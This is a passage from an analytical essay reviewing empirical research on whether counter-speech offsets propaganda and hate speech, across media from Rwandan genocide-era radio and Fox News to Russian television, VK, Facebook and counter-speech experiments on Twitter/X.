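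Jamming might still have saved lives, but most of the victims were already dead by the time of the Committee's appeal. To have its full effect, jamming would have had to start within days of the president's death. The US government usually presented the decision as one about cost and law, but by June, when it was weighing the option, jamming could do far less good than in early April.

### The other stations

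RTLM's listeners could in theory hear the other side on Radio Muhabura, a clandestine station run by the RPF. According to Mann, it strongly criticised the killings and broadcast President Bill Clinton's appeal for an end to the bloodshed. But it belonged to the army that RTLM was telling Hutu to fear, so it was the opposite of a surprising validator. The BBC and the Voice of America also reached Rwanda. Nobody measured how many Hutu listened to any of these stations during the genocide.

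Radio Rwanda was better placed than RTLM to call for calm, because it was the state broadcaster and had more transmitters. On the morning after the president's death, it played classical music while RTLM gave the news. Mann's memo describes Radio Rwanda's first broadcasts under the new government as calls for unity and vigilance that neither incited massacres nor condemned them. The station then seems to have gone off the air for part of April.

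The UN could have set up a station that belonged to neither army. Dallaire asked for one in January 1994, three months before the genocide. He wrote by hand on his copy of the memo, *Request for a Radio Station* (1994), "Losing the PR battle, need this." According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The "Genocide Fax"*, he and the mission's civilian head recommended a station again in a cable of 2 February. AFP's *UN launches radio stations in troubled countries* (1995) reports that the mission's station, Radio UNAMIR, was due to start in February 1995 with four hours of programmes a day, by which time the RPF had governed Rwanda for seven months.

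Another UN-backed station, Radio Gatashya, began broadcasting in August 1994 to almost a million Rwandans in refugee camps. Deseret News's *U.N. using radio in attempt to get refugees to go home* says the station started with advice on sanitation, hoping to win listeners' confidence before encouraging them to return. Aid workers had handed out about 800 radios. Both stations failed the timing condition because they began broadcasting only after the killing had ended.

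### Serbian radio in Croatia

Hostile broadcasts can also affect the people they attack. Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1991, and Croats fought the country's Serb minority, which Serbia supported, until 1995. Serbian public radio promoted Serbian nationalism during and after the war. Its transmitters served listeners in Serbia, but the signal crossed the border into Croatia, where people can easily understand Serbian.

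DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, checked reception with an ordinary radio in 139 Croatian villages near the border and calculated signal strength for 417. Unlike Yanagizawa-Drott, they could ask people whether they listened. Of those who said they could get Serbian radio, 78% listened at least occasionally and half did so several times a month. Many seem to have tuned in for Yugoslav-era songs and heard the politics in between.

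Extreme Croatian nationalist parties won more votes in 2007 in villages with better reception of Serbian radio, and graffiti insulting Serbs were more common there. Reception of Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, or of two popular Croatian stations had no such effect. *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2014), the journal version of the study, reports the same effects on votes and graffiti.

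The persuasion rate was only 3–4%, but it measures the share of listeners who moved away from the speaker. Moderate nationalists lost votes where reception was better, and in some estimates the social democrats gained, so the broadcasts seem to have divided Croatian voters as well as making some more extreme. The effect was not quite a backfire, because the station was not trying to persuade Croats.

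The economists also ran an experiment with 80 Croatian students in Vukovar, a town that had suffered badly in the war. Some heard only Croatian radio. Others heard a mixture of Croatian radio and either Serbian public radio or B92, a private Serbian station that was more neutral towards Croats. Both mixtures made students more hostile to Serbs, but the one with public radio had a larger effect. A reply from the other side may therefore do harm even when its tone is moderate, if it reminds listeners of an old enemy.

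This is a problem for the equal-access argument. If each nation's hostile radio makes both its own listeners and its neighbours more nationalist, equal airtime will leave both populations angrier instead of cancelling out the effects.

### A soap opera about reconciliation

After the genocide, several organisations used radio to try to reduce hatred. The best-known test of this approach is a field experiment that the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck published in 2009. A Dutch charity had produced *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a Rwandan soap opera about two villages that fall into conflict over land and favouritism, while some of their young people speak out against violence. Paluck randomly assigned communities to listen for a year to either *Musekeweya* or a soap opera about health. Researchers visited each month and played the episodes to groups of residents.

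The programme did little to change listeners' personal beliefs about prejudice and violence, but it changed their view of what people in their community did and should do, on subjects such as marriage between groups, trust and voicing disagreement. Their behaviour changed too. At the end of the year the researchers gave each group a stereo and a set of tapes to share. Groups that had followed the health programme tended to hand them to a local leader with little discussion, while those that had followed *Musekeweya* argued more and were more likely to share control.

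Because Paluck assigned the programmes at random, differences in geography or politics cannot easily explain these results. But she studied only about a dozen communities, and the researchers brought the programme to the listeners, whereas a broadcaster has to attract an audience. One of the behaviours she measured, sharing a stereo, is also much easier than refusing to join a militia.

Paluck's next experiment, published in 2010, shows that more discussion does not always help. In the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, all the regions in the study received a soap opera about conflict, and some also received a talk show afterwards that encouraged listeners to discuss it. People who could hear the talk show discussed the issues more, but they also became less tolerant, thought more about their grievances and were less willing to help people they disliked.

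### Calling rebels home

Radio can also reach the people doing the killing. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group that filled its ranks by abducting children, spent its later years in the forests of Congo, the Central African Republic and South Sudan. Local FM stations broadcast appeals for its fighters to give up. Former rebels described their return home, and announcers explained how and where to surrender safely.

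The economists Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes measured the effect of these messages in a 2020 study. They mapped the stations' coverage and how much airtime each gave to defection messages. They then used the terrain to separate the effect of the messages from that of location, and followed the same areas from year to year. More messaging led to more defections, fewer deaths, fewer attacks on civilians and fewer clashes with security forces.

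This is the clearest evidence that a broadcast intended to reduce violence did so during a conflict. The messages had an unusual advantage because many of the fighters had been forced to join and needed to know that they could leave without being shot or jailed. Uganda's amnesty and the people on the ground who received defectors made that promise believable. The rebels also had no station of their own to answer with.

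### State radio after the genocide

Rwanda's new RPF-led government used Radio Rwanda to promote a single national identity and discouraged people from calling themselves Hutu or Tutsi. In a 2019 study, Arthur Blouin and Sharun Mukand compared people in places with good and bad reception, which again varied because of the hills. They used experimental tasks as well as questions, because Rwandans knew which answers the government would like.

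People with better exposure to the government's broadcasts paid less attention to ethnicity, trusted members of the other group more and were more willing to meet them face to face. Blouin and Mukand conclude that attitudes had really changed. This goes further than Paluck's result, perhaps because people had been hearing the state's message for years instead of one programme for a year. But the government also punished speech it considered divisive, so its opponents had little chance to reply. The broadcasts show that a monopoly can promote trust as well as hatred.

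### Did calming radio compete with hate radio?

The studies' results are not on one scale, and the two sides were rarely on the air together:

| Broadcast | What researchers compared | Main result | Rival broadcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTLM, 1994 | Villages with more and less reception | 12–13% more prosecutions per standard deviation of coverage | Rebel and foreign stations, with unknown audiences |
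| Serbian public radio in Croatia, 2007 | Villages with and without reception | Persuasion rate of 3–4% for extreme Croatian nationalists | Croatian stations |
| *Musekeweya* | Randomly chosen listening groups | Changed norms and behaviour, but few beliefs | None in the experiment |
| Defection messages | Areas with more and less messaging, over time | More defections and fewer deaths | None from the rebels |
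| Radio Rwanda after 1994 | Places with more and less reception | More trust between groups | Little open opposition |

These figures don't show whether hatred or reconciliation is easier to broadcast. Murder prosecutions can't be compared directly with answers to questions about trust, and nobody can count the attacks that a calming programme prevents. The cases suggest that radio changes behaviour most when it tells listeners what others will do or what will happen to them. RTLM promised killers that nobody would punish them, and the defection messages promised rebels safety.

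Burundi, Rwanda's southern neighbour, which also had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority, came closest to a direct contest between hate radio and peace radio. Pentagon notes from July 1995 describe an anti-Tutsi station that Hutu extremists were running near the border with Zaire. American officials discussed finding and destroying it, or helping Burundi's government to jam it. That year the American charity Search for Common Ground opened Studio Ijambo, where Hutu and Tutsi journalists made news and drama together for Burundian radio. Some Burundians could probably hear both, but no researcher seems to have compared these listeners with people who could hear only one.

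## Television with rival channels, 1996–2025

American cable television allows a comparison that Burundi does not, because towns got a new conservative news channel in different years, while rival news was already on the air everywhere. Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996. The Cable News Network (CNN) had been broadcasting since 1980, and the older networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, had long had national news programmes. Fox's admirers saw it as an overdue reply to those channels and its critics saw it as Republican propaganda, but the evidence on votes is the same either way.

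### Towns with and without Fox News

A cable company could carry only so many channels, so adding Fox News often meant dropping another one. Nine in ten towns had a single cable company, and whether it offered Fox News by 2000 depended partly on when its owner had signed a contract. AT&T's systems carried the channel in 32.5% of their towns, while Adelphia, which had signed late, carried it in 7.5%. DellaVigna and Kaplan used these differences to compare 9,256 towns in *The Fox News Effect* (2007).

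Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News than in towns that did not. Whether a town got the channel did not predict how its vote had shifted between 1988 and 1996, before Fox News could have had any influence. The Republican share in Senate races also rose by about 0.7 points more in towns with Fox News, although the channel hardly mentioned most of the candidates, so viewers seem to have moved towards the party as a whole.

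Turnout rose too, mainly in Democratic districts. Some of the effect therefore came from conservatives who would otherwise have stayed at home.

The persuasion rate depends on who counts as a viewer. About 17% of people said they had watched Fox in the past week, but only 3.5% of those who kept a diary recorded a full half-hour of it. Fox won over 3–8% of its non-Republican viewers by the first measure and 11–28% by the second. As with Coughlin's rate, the higher range is an overestimate if occasional viewers also changed their votes.

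An earlier draft of the study found no effect. It weighted villages and cities equally, included 546 towns with doubtful data and covered fewer states. DellaVigna and Kaplan have good reasons for the changes, but a result that appears only after them needs confirmation from another method.

They also found that ten extra cable channels reduced Fox's effect by 0.13 to 0.19 points. Competition may have weakened propaganda, as the equal-access argument predicts, but every town in the sample already had CNN and the networks' news, so the extra channels may just have given people something else to watch. Fox's effect had not shrunk by 2004, even though its rivals had had four more years to respond.

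### Channel numbers

By the mid-2000s almost every cable system carried Fox, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) instead compared towns where Fox had different channel numbers. Someone flicking upwards from the big networks reaches channel 25 sooner than channel 65, and Fox's number in a given town often depended on which slot was free when the cable company added it. Where Fox's number was one standard deviation lower, people watched it for about 2.5 minutes more each week.

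Satellite subscribers provided a check, because their channel list is the same nationwide. If cable companies had given Fox low channel numbers in places that already liked it, satellite subscribers there should also have watched more Fox, but they did not.

Those 2.5 extra minutes raised the Republican vote by about 0.3 points in 2008. This implies that an extra hour a week would raise it by about 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 15. When Martin and Yurukoglu compared only places within the same county, the estimate was similar but no longer statistically significant.

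Martin and Yurukoglu also found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had treated as lacking Fox in 2000 actually had it. With corrected data, the earlier method gives an effect on the 2000 vote of 0.26 to 0.36 points, while Martin and Yurukoglu's own model gives 0.46. By both methods, the effect was small but real.

### Fox News and MSNBC

MSNBC, which also began in 1996, was the closest Fox had to an opposing channel. It had no clear political leaning until about 2006, when it began moving to the left. Watching an extra 2.5 minutes of MSNBC a week had no detectable effect on the vote, though the estimate was imprecise.

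To go further, Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which people choose what to watch, drift towards the politics of the channels they have chosen, and then vote. It gives these figures:

| Election | Republican vote lost if cable had not carried Fox | Democrats watching Fox whom it converted | Republicans watching MSNBC whom it converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 points | 58% | 16% |
| 2004 | 3.59 points | 27% | 0% |
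| 2008 | 6.34 points | 28% | 8% |

Fox's effect grew because its audience roughly doubled and its coverage moved to the right. MSNBC's turn to the left fell far short of offsetting this. It reduced the Republican vote share by only 0.09 points in 2008, because the channel had a small audience and its coverage was still politically close to CNN's.

The comparison somewhat understates MSNBC's influence, because the Fox figure estimates the effect of removing a whole channel from cable, while the MSNBC figure estimates only the effect of changing a channel's politics. Ali Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that removing MSNBC could also flip a close election.

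The largest Fox figure is hard to believe. People watched Fox for about an hour a week on average, so the model extrapolates from a difference of 2.5 minutes to one about 24 times as large. The figure also implies that the Republican John McCain, who won about 46% of the vote in 2008, would have won about 40% without Fox, close to Barry Goldwater's share in his landslide defeat in 1964. The figures for 2000, when both methods can be used, are much more reliable.

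### Audiences that sorted themselves

Until 2004 the audiences of Fox and MSNBC had a similar mix of Republicans and Democrats. By 2008, according to the model, about three quarters of Fox's viewers were Republican voters and about 60% of MSNBC's were Democratic voters. Pew Research Center surveys show the audiences separating at about the same time.

The model suggests that this sorting prevented the channels from balancing each other, because each would have had the most influence on the people least inclined to watch it. In 2008, three more minutes of Fox a week would have made a typical Democrat about 1.0 percentage point more likely to vote Republican, and a typical Republican only 0.4 points more likely. Three more minutes of MSNBC would have made the typical Republican 0.7 points less likely to vote Republican, and the typical Democrat 0.1 points less likely.

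Martin and Yurukoglu then simulated ten years of viewing by people with no preference for like-minded news. Opinion split into two camps in their main simulation but not in this one, because viewers heard both sides. The public as a whole still moved to the right, because Fox was further from the centre than its rivals and shifted its viewers' opinions more. Equal attention therefore doesn't guarantee that two sides cancel out if one of them takes a more extreme position.

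When the simulation included the preference, polarisation rose by about 2.5% in ten years. A long-running national survey found a similar rise, although that rise was barely distinguishable from zero. Polarisation would have had to rise by nearly 60% for the simulated public to become as polarised as the House of Representatives.

Ownership could matter more than slant. In the model, a single owner of all three channels could have moved the 2008 vote by 29 points between the best result for one party and the best for the other, compared with under 5 points in 2000. These worst-case estimates ignore the ratings the owner would lose, but they suggest that rivalry limited the channels' influence without cancelling it.

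### Russia's independent channel

Russian viewers in 1999 had much less choice. In the parliamentary election that December, two of the three main national channels followed the government's line. The third, NTV, belonged to the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky and supported the opposition. About three quarters of the population could receive it. NTV had inherited transmitters built for a Soviet educational channel, so the politics of the 1990s had little effect on who could receive it.

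Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared places with and without the NTV signal. Where people could watch it, the government's party received 8.9 percentage points less of the vote, and the main opposition parties together received 6.3 points more. Turnout was 3.8 points lower, which suggests that some of the government's likely supporters did not vote.

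An 8.9-point loss is very large for a party that won about 23% nationally. In an earlier draft, Enikolopov and colleagues put the government party's loss at 2.5 points and the opposition's gain at 2.1, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. They also found in that draft that NTV had less influence on people with other sources of political news, which fits its large effect in a country where most viewers had few alternatives.

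NTV shows that one channel can do a lot to counter two others if people watch it. It was also easy to remove. Police briefly jailed Gusinsky in June 2000, and in April 2001 Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company to which NTV owed money, took over the channel. Many of its journalists moved to another station, TV-6, which went off the air in January 2002. Its successor, TVS, lasted until June 2003. By the next parliamentary election, in December 2003, the government's opponents had no national channel.

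### Russian television in Ukraine

Martin and Yurukoglu's model assumes that viewers always move towards the channel they watch, so it could not have detected backfire. Evidence from Ukraine can test for it. In 2014 protesters drove President Viktor Yanukovych from office, Russia annexed Crimea, and Russian-backed separatists began a war in the east. Ukraine's authorities told cable companies to stop carrying the main Russian channels, but analogue signals still crossed the border. Some Ukrainian towns received them clearly while neighbouring towns got no signal.

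*Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) used this difference to study that year's presidential and parliamentary elections. Russian television persuaded people who already leaned towards pro-Russian candidates. People who leaned the other way either did not react or moved further from Russia. Pro-Russian politicians gained overall, but only because most people in the border area had previously supported such candidates. The same programmes might have lost them votes in western Ukraine. Surveys also showed that attitudes had changed, so the broadcasts had done more than bring existing supporters to the polls.

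Glaeser and Sunstein's trusting and suspicious listeners would produce this pattern, and Serbian radio seems to have produced it in Croatia. It makes replying difficult. According to Hromadske's *This Is What Russian Propaganda Really Does To People*, Leonid Peisakhin argues that directly countering biased Russian coverage may do more harm than good, because such coverage entrenches existing divisions. That is plausible, but the study measured the effect of Russian television, not of Ukrainian replies to it. A reply from someone pro-Russian viewers trusted might have done better than one from Kyiv.

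Ukraine continued to rely mainly on bans, and its opponents found a way around them. Riddle's *Informational policy* describes how Taras Kozak, a member of parliament, bought three Ukrainian news channels, NewsOne, 112 Ukraine and ZIK, between October 2018 and June 2019. Many people believed their real owner was Viktor Medvedchuk, a pro-Russian politician with close personal ties to Vladimir Putin. In February 2021 President Volodymyr Zelensky imposed sanctions that took all three off the air. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, treats the sanctions as a response to information warfare. The affair shows that an outsider barred from a country's transmitters can still acquire a channel that already uses them.

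### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In all these cases viewers chose what to watch. In a 2020 field experiment, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla instead paid viewers to change what they watched. They published the results in the *Journal of Politics* as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla 2025).

The researchers recruited registered voters who regularly watched Fox and rarely watched CNN. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), the roughly 800 participants reported watching an average of about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% were Republicans. The researchers randomly chose more than 300 of them to watch CNN for a month. They paid these viewers $15 an hour for up to seven hours a week, according to News Literacy Matters' *Can changing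 your media diet change your attitudes* (2022), and gave them paid quizzes to check that they were paying attention.

This audience should have been among the hardest to persuade, yet those who watched CNN became more supportive of voting by post and more critical of Donald Trump, then president, and other Republican politicians. They also became less likely to think that Fox would report something bad that Trump had done. Columbia Journalism Review reports that their party identification did not change, nor did their attitudes on race, climate change and policing.

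Broockman and Kalla attribute much of this to what they call partisan coverage filtering. They told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that networks choose which facts to report based on whether those facts help their side. Fox viewers had therefore missed some stories altogether, and CNN could change their views by reporting facts that were new to them, without having to win an argument. This would also explain why views on long-familiar subjects such as race did not change.

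The experiment probably understates what a complete switch would do. Truth or Fiction points out that the researchers did not tell anyone to stop watching Fox, so viewers could have recorded it for later. But people who accept money to watch a channel they dislike may be more open-minded than those who refuse. Broockman and Kalla also did not pay any CNN viewers to watch Fox, so we cannot tell from the study whether they would have been as easy to move.

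After a month of hearing the other side, most of the viewers went back to their old habits once the payments stopped, and most of the effects had faded by a later survey.

Another American experiment grouped people by the news they actually consumed, with less hopeful results. People who consumed one-sided news hardly changed their attitudes, and the changes that did occur usually came from sources that already shared their politics. This conflicts with Martin and Yurukoglu's finding that channels have most influence on viewers with opposing politics. Payment may explain part of the difference from Broockman and Kalla's result, since their viewers were paid to watch hours of CNN and had to remember what they saw.

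CNN had been available to Fox's viewers all along at no extra cost, but they did not want to watch it. In the experiment, paying one viewer to watch cost up to $420 for four weeks. At that rate, paying a million viewers for the same period would cost up to $420 million, and the researchers' results suggest that the payments would have to continue.

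## The internet and social media, 2006–2026

CNN needed studios and a cable slot to reach a Fox viewer, whereas anyone with a phone can post on a social network. The internet therefore comes closer than any earlier medium to meeting the entry condition. Around the time of the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010, optimists called the internet "liberation technology" and expected dissenters to gain most from it. The writer Evgeny Morozov warned in 2011 that dictators would use the same networks for cheap propaganda and surveillance.

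### A Russian network and the protests of 2011

Pavel Durov launched VKontakte (VK), which became Russia's most popular social network, in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He recruited the first members through a university forum and approved each account himself. These students then brought in friends and relatives from their home cities, which gave VK a lasting head start there.

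Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, used this accident to measure VK's effect on protest in 625 cities. They predicted each city's VK membership in 2011 from how many students in Durov's age group it had sent to the university, adjusting for the numbers in slightly older and younger groups. In December 2011, fraud in the parliamentary elections set off demonstrations across the country. About 13% of cities had a protest on the first weekend. A 10% increase in a city's VK users raised the probability of a protest that weekend by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. In the cities that had protests, only about 0.4% of residents took part.

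VK did not turn its users against the government. Cities with more users gave more votes to pro-government candidates in 2008, 2011 and 2012. In a survey just before the 2011 election, people in those cities were more likely to give the government the highest rating and less likely to say they might join a protest. Most VK posts about politicians were neutral, and many were jokes.

The network therefore probably increased protest by helping users to coordinate. Its effect was greater in larger cities, as one would expect from coordination. Among larger cities, protests were also rarer where users were split between VK and Facebook, even though people discussed the fraud on both. VK helped the opposition to bring people out to protest, but it also helped the government to win votes.

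The researchers later found that they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 cities, which distorted two control variables, the distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023, *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*). With the correct distances, the students' home cities no longer predicted VK membership, so the method stopped working. The researchers attribute this to the near-perfect correlation between the two distances. Using driving distances instead restored the effect on protests, at 4.3 points, but the effect on pro-government votes shrank and became borderline for 2011 and 2016. They chose this remedy after the original version had failed, which weakens the evidence a little, although using only one of the two distances also gave results close to the original ones.

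### Mobile internet and trust in governments

VK seems to have been unusual in making a government more popular. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya's *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2020) studied the spread of third-generation (3G) mobile networks, the first that let people browse freely and watch videos on their phones. It used surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, and compared regions that got coverage at different times.

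Over the decade, coverage in the average region expanded to a further 39% of the population. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share of people who thought the government corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77%. In regions where coverage jumped by more than 50 points in a year, approval had been steady beforehand and fell immediately afterwards. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts, had no such effect.

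To check that coverage was not just arriving where governments were becoming unpopular, the economists also used lightning, which damages equipment and slows construction. In poorer countries, this method gave estimates about 2.5 times as large as the ordinary comparison did. These estimates imply a persuasion rate of 115%, which is impossible unless smartphone owners passed on what they saw to people without smartphones. The ordinary comparison gives a more believable rate of at most 17.6% for the whole sample.

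The effect of 3G on approval of the government depended on censorship. Where governments censored the internet, 3G brought people online but did not change their opinion of the government. It reduced approval most where the state controlled newspapers and television but left the internet alone. Censoring governments may differ from others in other ways, but the pattern suggests that people were reacting to news they could not get elsewhere. Much of that news was accurate. Real corruption scandals raised perceived corruption more in regions with 3G, and in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark, 3G coverage improved people's opinion of the government.

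Guriev and colleagues also examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. The decade's growth in coverage reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties, including the Greens, gained nothing. Populists in government also lost votes. Turnout fell by 2 points, which explains part of the change.

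Every party could post online, but the effects did not cancel out. The internet hurt whoever was in power, and among their opponents it helped only those who attacked the whole political establishment. Exposure of corruption can explain the governments' losses, but not why populists did better than other opponents. False stories may have contributed, but the economists had no data to test this.

### Uncensored internet in Beijing

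In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested whether people would read blocked foreign websites if they could. Their field experiment followed nearly 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months. They gave randomly chosen students a free tool for getting round China's "Great Firewall", which blocks sites such as Facebook, Google and *The New York Times*.

Nearly half of these students never activated the tool, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites. Free access alone left their knowledge and opinions essentially unchanged.

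For four months, Chen and Yang also gave some of the students quizzes with cash rewards for answers found in blocked foreign news. These students began reading foreign news regularly and continued after the rewards ended, and some later paid to keep their access. They learned about events that the censors had hidden, trusted the government less, became more pessimistic about China's economy and were more likely to plan to leave the country.

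These students kept their new habit, unlike Broockman and Kalla's Fox viewers. One likely reason is that the Fox viewers already had a firm opinion of CNN, while the Chinese students had underestimated foreign news because they had never read much of it.

Students told their roommates a little of what they had learned. Chen and Yang calculate that China's censorship could survive even if many more people had free access, because few would look for political news and those who did would tell too few others. Elite students in the capital are not typical citizens, but they were probably more interested in foreign news than most. The study mainly measured students' beliefs and intentions, not whether they acted against the government.

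Censors can create demand for uncensored information by blocking something people already enjoy. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) studied China's sudden block on Instagram in 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Millions of users obtained tools to get around the block. Many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which had been blocked for years, and began reading forbidden political pages on Wikipedia.

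The Chinese government also competes for attention. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts (2017) estimate that it fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Most praise the country or change the subject rather than answer critics.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Germany received about a million refugees in 2015 and 2016. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents, from graffiti to arson and assault, in 4,466 municipalities. They also collected posts from the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), an anti-immigration party. The page had more followers than any other German party's. Users could post on it directly, and it carried no warning that hateful comments would be deleted.

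In weeks when the AfD's Facebook page carried more posts about refugees, attacks on refugees rose more in places with more AfD Facebook users. That could be because people in these places were already more hostile to refugees, or because they were reacting to the same events on television. To test this, Müller and Schwarz looked at Facebook outages across Germany and local internet failures, which cut people off from Facebook without changing their views or what was on television. During these outages, attacks no longer rose more in those places, which suggests that neither hostility nor television explains the pattern.

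The result also held when the economists measured Facebook use by the number of local users on Nutella's page, which attracts all kinds of people. The link was weaker in weeks when the Brexit vote or Donald Trump's election dominated the news. Posts about the European Union on the AfD page did not predict attacks.

Outages are rare, however. Facebook outages affected about nine of the 111 weeks, and local outages affected a few hundred combinations of municipality and week. At the average rate of 0.007 attacks per municipality per week, that many local outages would normally coincide with only two or three attacks. The estimate from local outages therefore rests on very few events, although the two kinds of outage give similar results.

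Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook spread existing hostility and pushed some people to act on it. They cannot tell whether users became more hostile or learned that others would approve. In the journal version (2021), they add that right-wing social media posts were narrower in content and more loaded than news reports. In June 2017 the German parliament passed a law allowing fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to remove obviously illegal posts.

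### Russian trolls in the 2016 election

Foreign governments can also open social media accounts. During the 2016 US presidential campaign the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans and generally favoured Trump. At least 32 million American users may have seen their posts.

Few American Twitter users often saw posts from Russian influence accounts during the 2016 election. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American users more than once and collected the posts that had appeared in their feeds. In the last month of the election campaign, respondents had an average of about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The typical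 respondent had none from the Russian accounts, while 1% of respondents received 70% of the Russian posts and 10% received 98%.

The posts also mostly reached people who needed no persuading. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, usually through reposts by people they followed. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in people's policy views, polarisation or vote.

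This is good evidence that the posts did not convert large numbers of Twitter users. It is weaker evidence about the 1% who saw the most posts, only about 15 people in the sample. The study did not randomly assign who saw the posts, and its data leave out the agency's work on Facebook and Instagram. It also does not cover Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails, which reached the public mainly through ordinary news coverage.

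Experiments on Facebook and Instagram also found small effects on political attitudes. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid randomly chosen American users to leave one of these platforms for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving had little or no effect on polarisation or turnout. But the users' friends stayed on the platform and kept talking to them, so the experiment could not measure the platform's effect on the country as a whole.

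### The spread of false news

The best-known evidence that the internet favours falsehood is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). It covers about 126,000 chains of reposts on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, all of stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged. A false story was 70% more likely to be reposted than a true one, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds at similar rates, so people caused the difference. Vosoughi and colleagues suggest that false stories spread more because they were more novel.

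The study compared only stories that someone had thought worth checking, so its results may not apply to news in general. Most true news is never fact-checked, and the true stories that are checked are odd enough to be doubted. Vosoughi and colleagues found similar results with a second set of stories, checked by students, but these were also rumours, not ordinary news. If falsehood does generally travel that fast, counter-speech will usually arrive too late.

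Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data and found that when they compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, the differences in how they spread disappeared. False stories had gone further and faster mainly because each person who saw one was slightly more likely to repost it. This makes the problem easier to tackle, because even a small drop in people's willingness to repost a story can shrink its audience considerably.

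Audiences for false news are concentrated, like the Russian trolls' audience. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1% of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 campaign. The 2018 result is best read as a finding about contested rumours on Twitter before 2018, when the platform did much less to label or slow them.

### Replies to hate speech

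On a social network, a critic can reply beneath an offending post, where its author and readers may see the reply. Dominik Hangartner and colleagues (2021) tested this on 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Some users received a reply appealing to empathy with the people they had attacked, while others received a joke, a warning about the consequences or no reply. The appeals to empathy led more users to delete the post and slightly reduced their xenophobic posts over the next four weeks. Jokes and warnings had no consistent effect.

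Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, ran a larger trial on 2,102 xenophobic tweets in the United States. Researchers replied to the tweets within 24 hours from accounts created for the trial. Some replies only expressed disapproval. The others asked the user to imagine the victim's position, reminded them of being attacked online themselves or told them about a victim's experience.

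| Outcome over four weeks | No reply | Disapproval | Appeal to the victim's perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Average likes for the tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Average reposts of the tweet | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Xenophobic share of the author's later tweets | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Only the appeals to the victim's perspective had statistically significant effects, on deletions and likes. The effect on likes was only borderline significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. The drop in later xenophobic tweets that Hangartner's team had found was not significant in this study.

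Few of the people who wrote the tweets seem to have changed their minds. Of the 418 who answered the researchers, 13 apologised and 180 repeated the insult or attacked the reply. Some who deleted a tweet may only have been embarrassed. The fall in likes suggests that replies also affect other readers, but the tweets averaged only about two likes to begin with, so the trial cannot show what a reply does to a post that millions see.

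Writing thousands of replies by hand is slow, so Dominik Bär, Abdurahman Maarouf and Stefan Feuerriegel (2024) tested replies written by a large language model in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*. Their field experiment covered 2,664 users of X (formerly Twitter) who had posted hateful content. Some received a reply that the model had written for their post, and others received a standard message. A standard warning about the consequences reduced hateful posting, but the model's tailored replies did not, and may have made it worse. A single unrequested reply gives a model little chance to persuade, and later experiments let people talk to a chatbot at length.

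Ordinary users may not need a special technique to counter hate. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2025) analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. Opinions stated plainly and without insults, even when unsupported by facts, were followed by the least hatred. But people may choose to comment politely in discussions that are already calmer, which an analysis of real conversations cannot fully rule out.

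### Crowd-written notes

In 2021 Twitter began testing what is now called Community Notes, a different kind of reply in which volunteers write short corrections and other volunteers rate them. A note appears beneath a post only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past find it helpful. Their agreement is similar to an endorsement from what Glaeser and Sunstein call a surprising validator.

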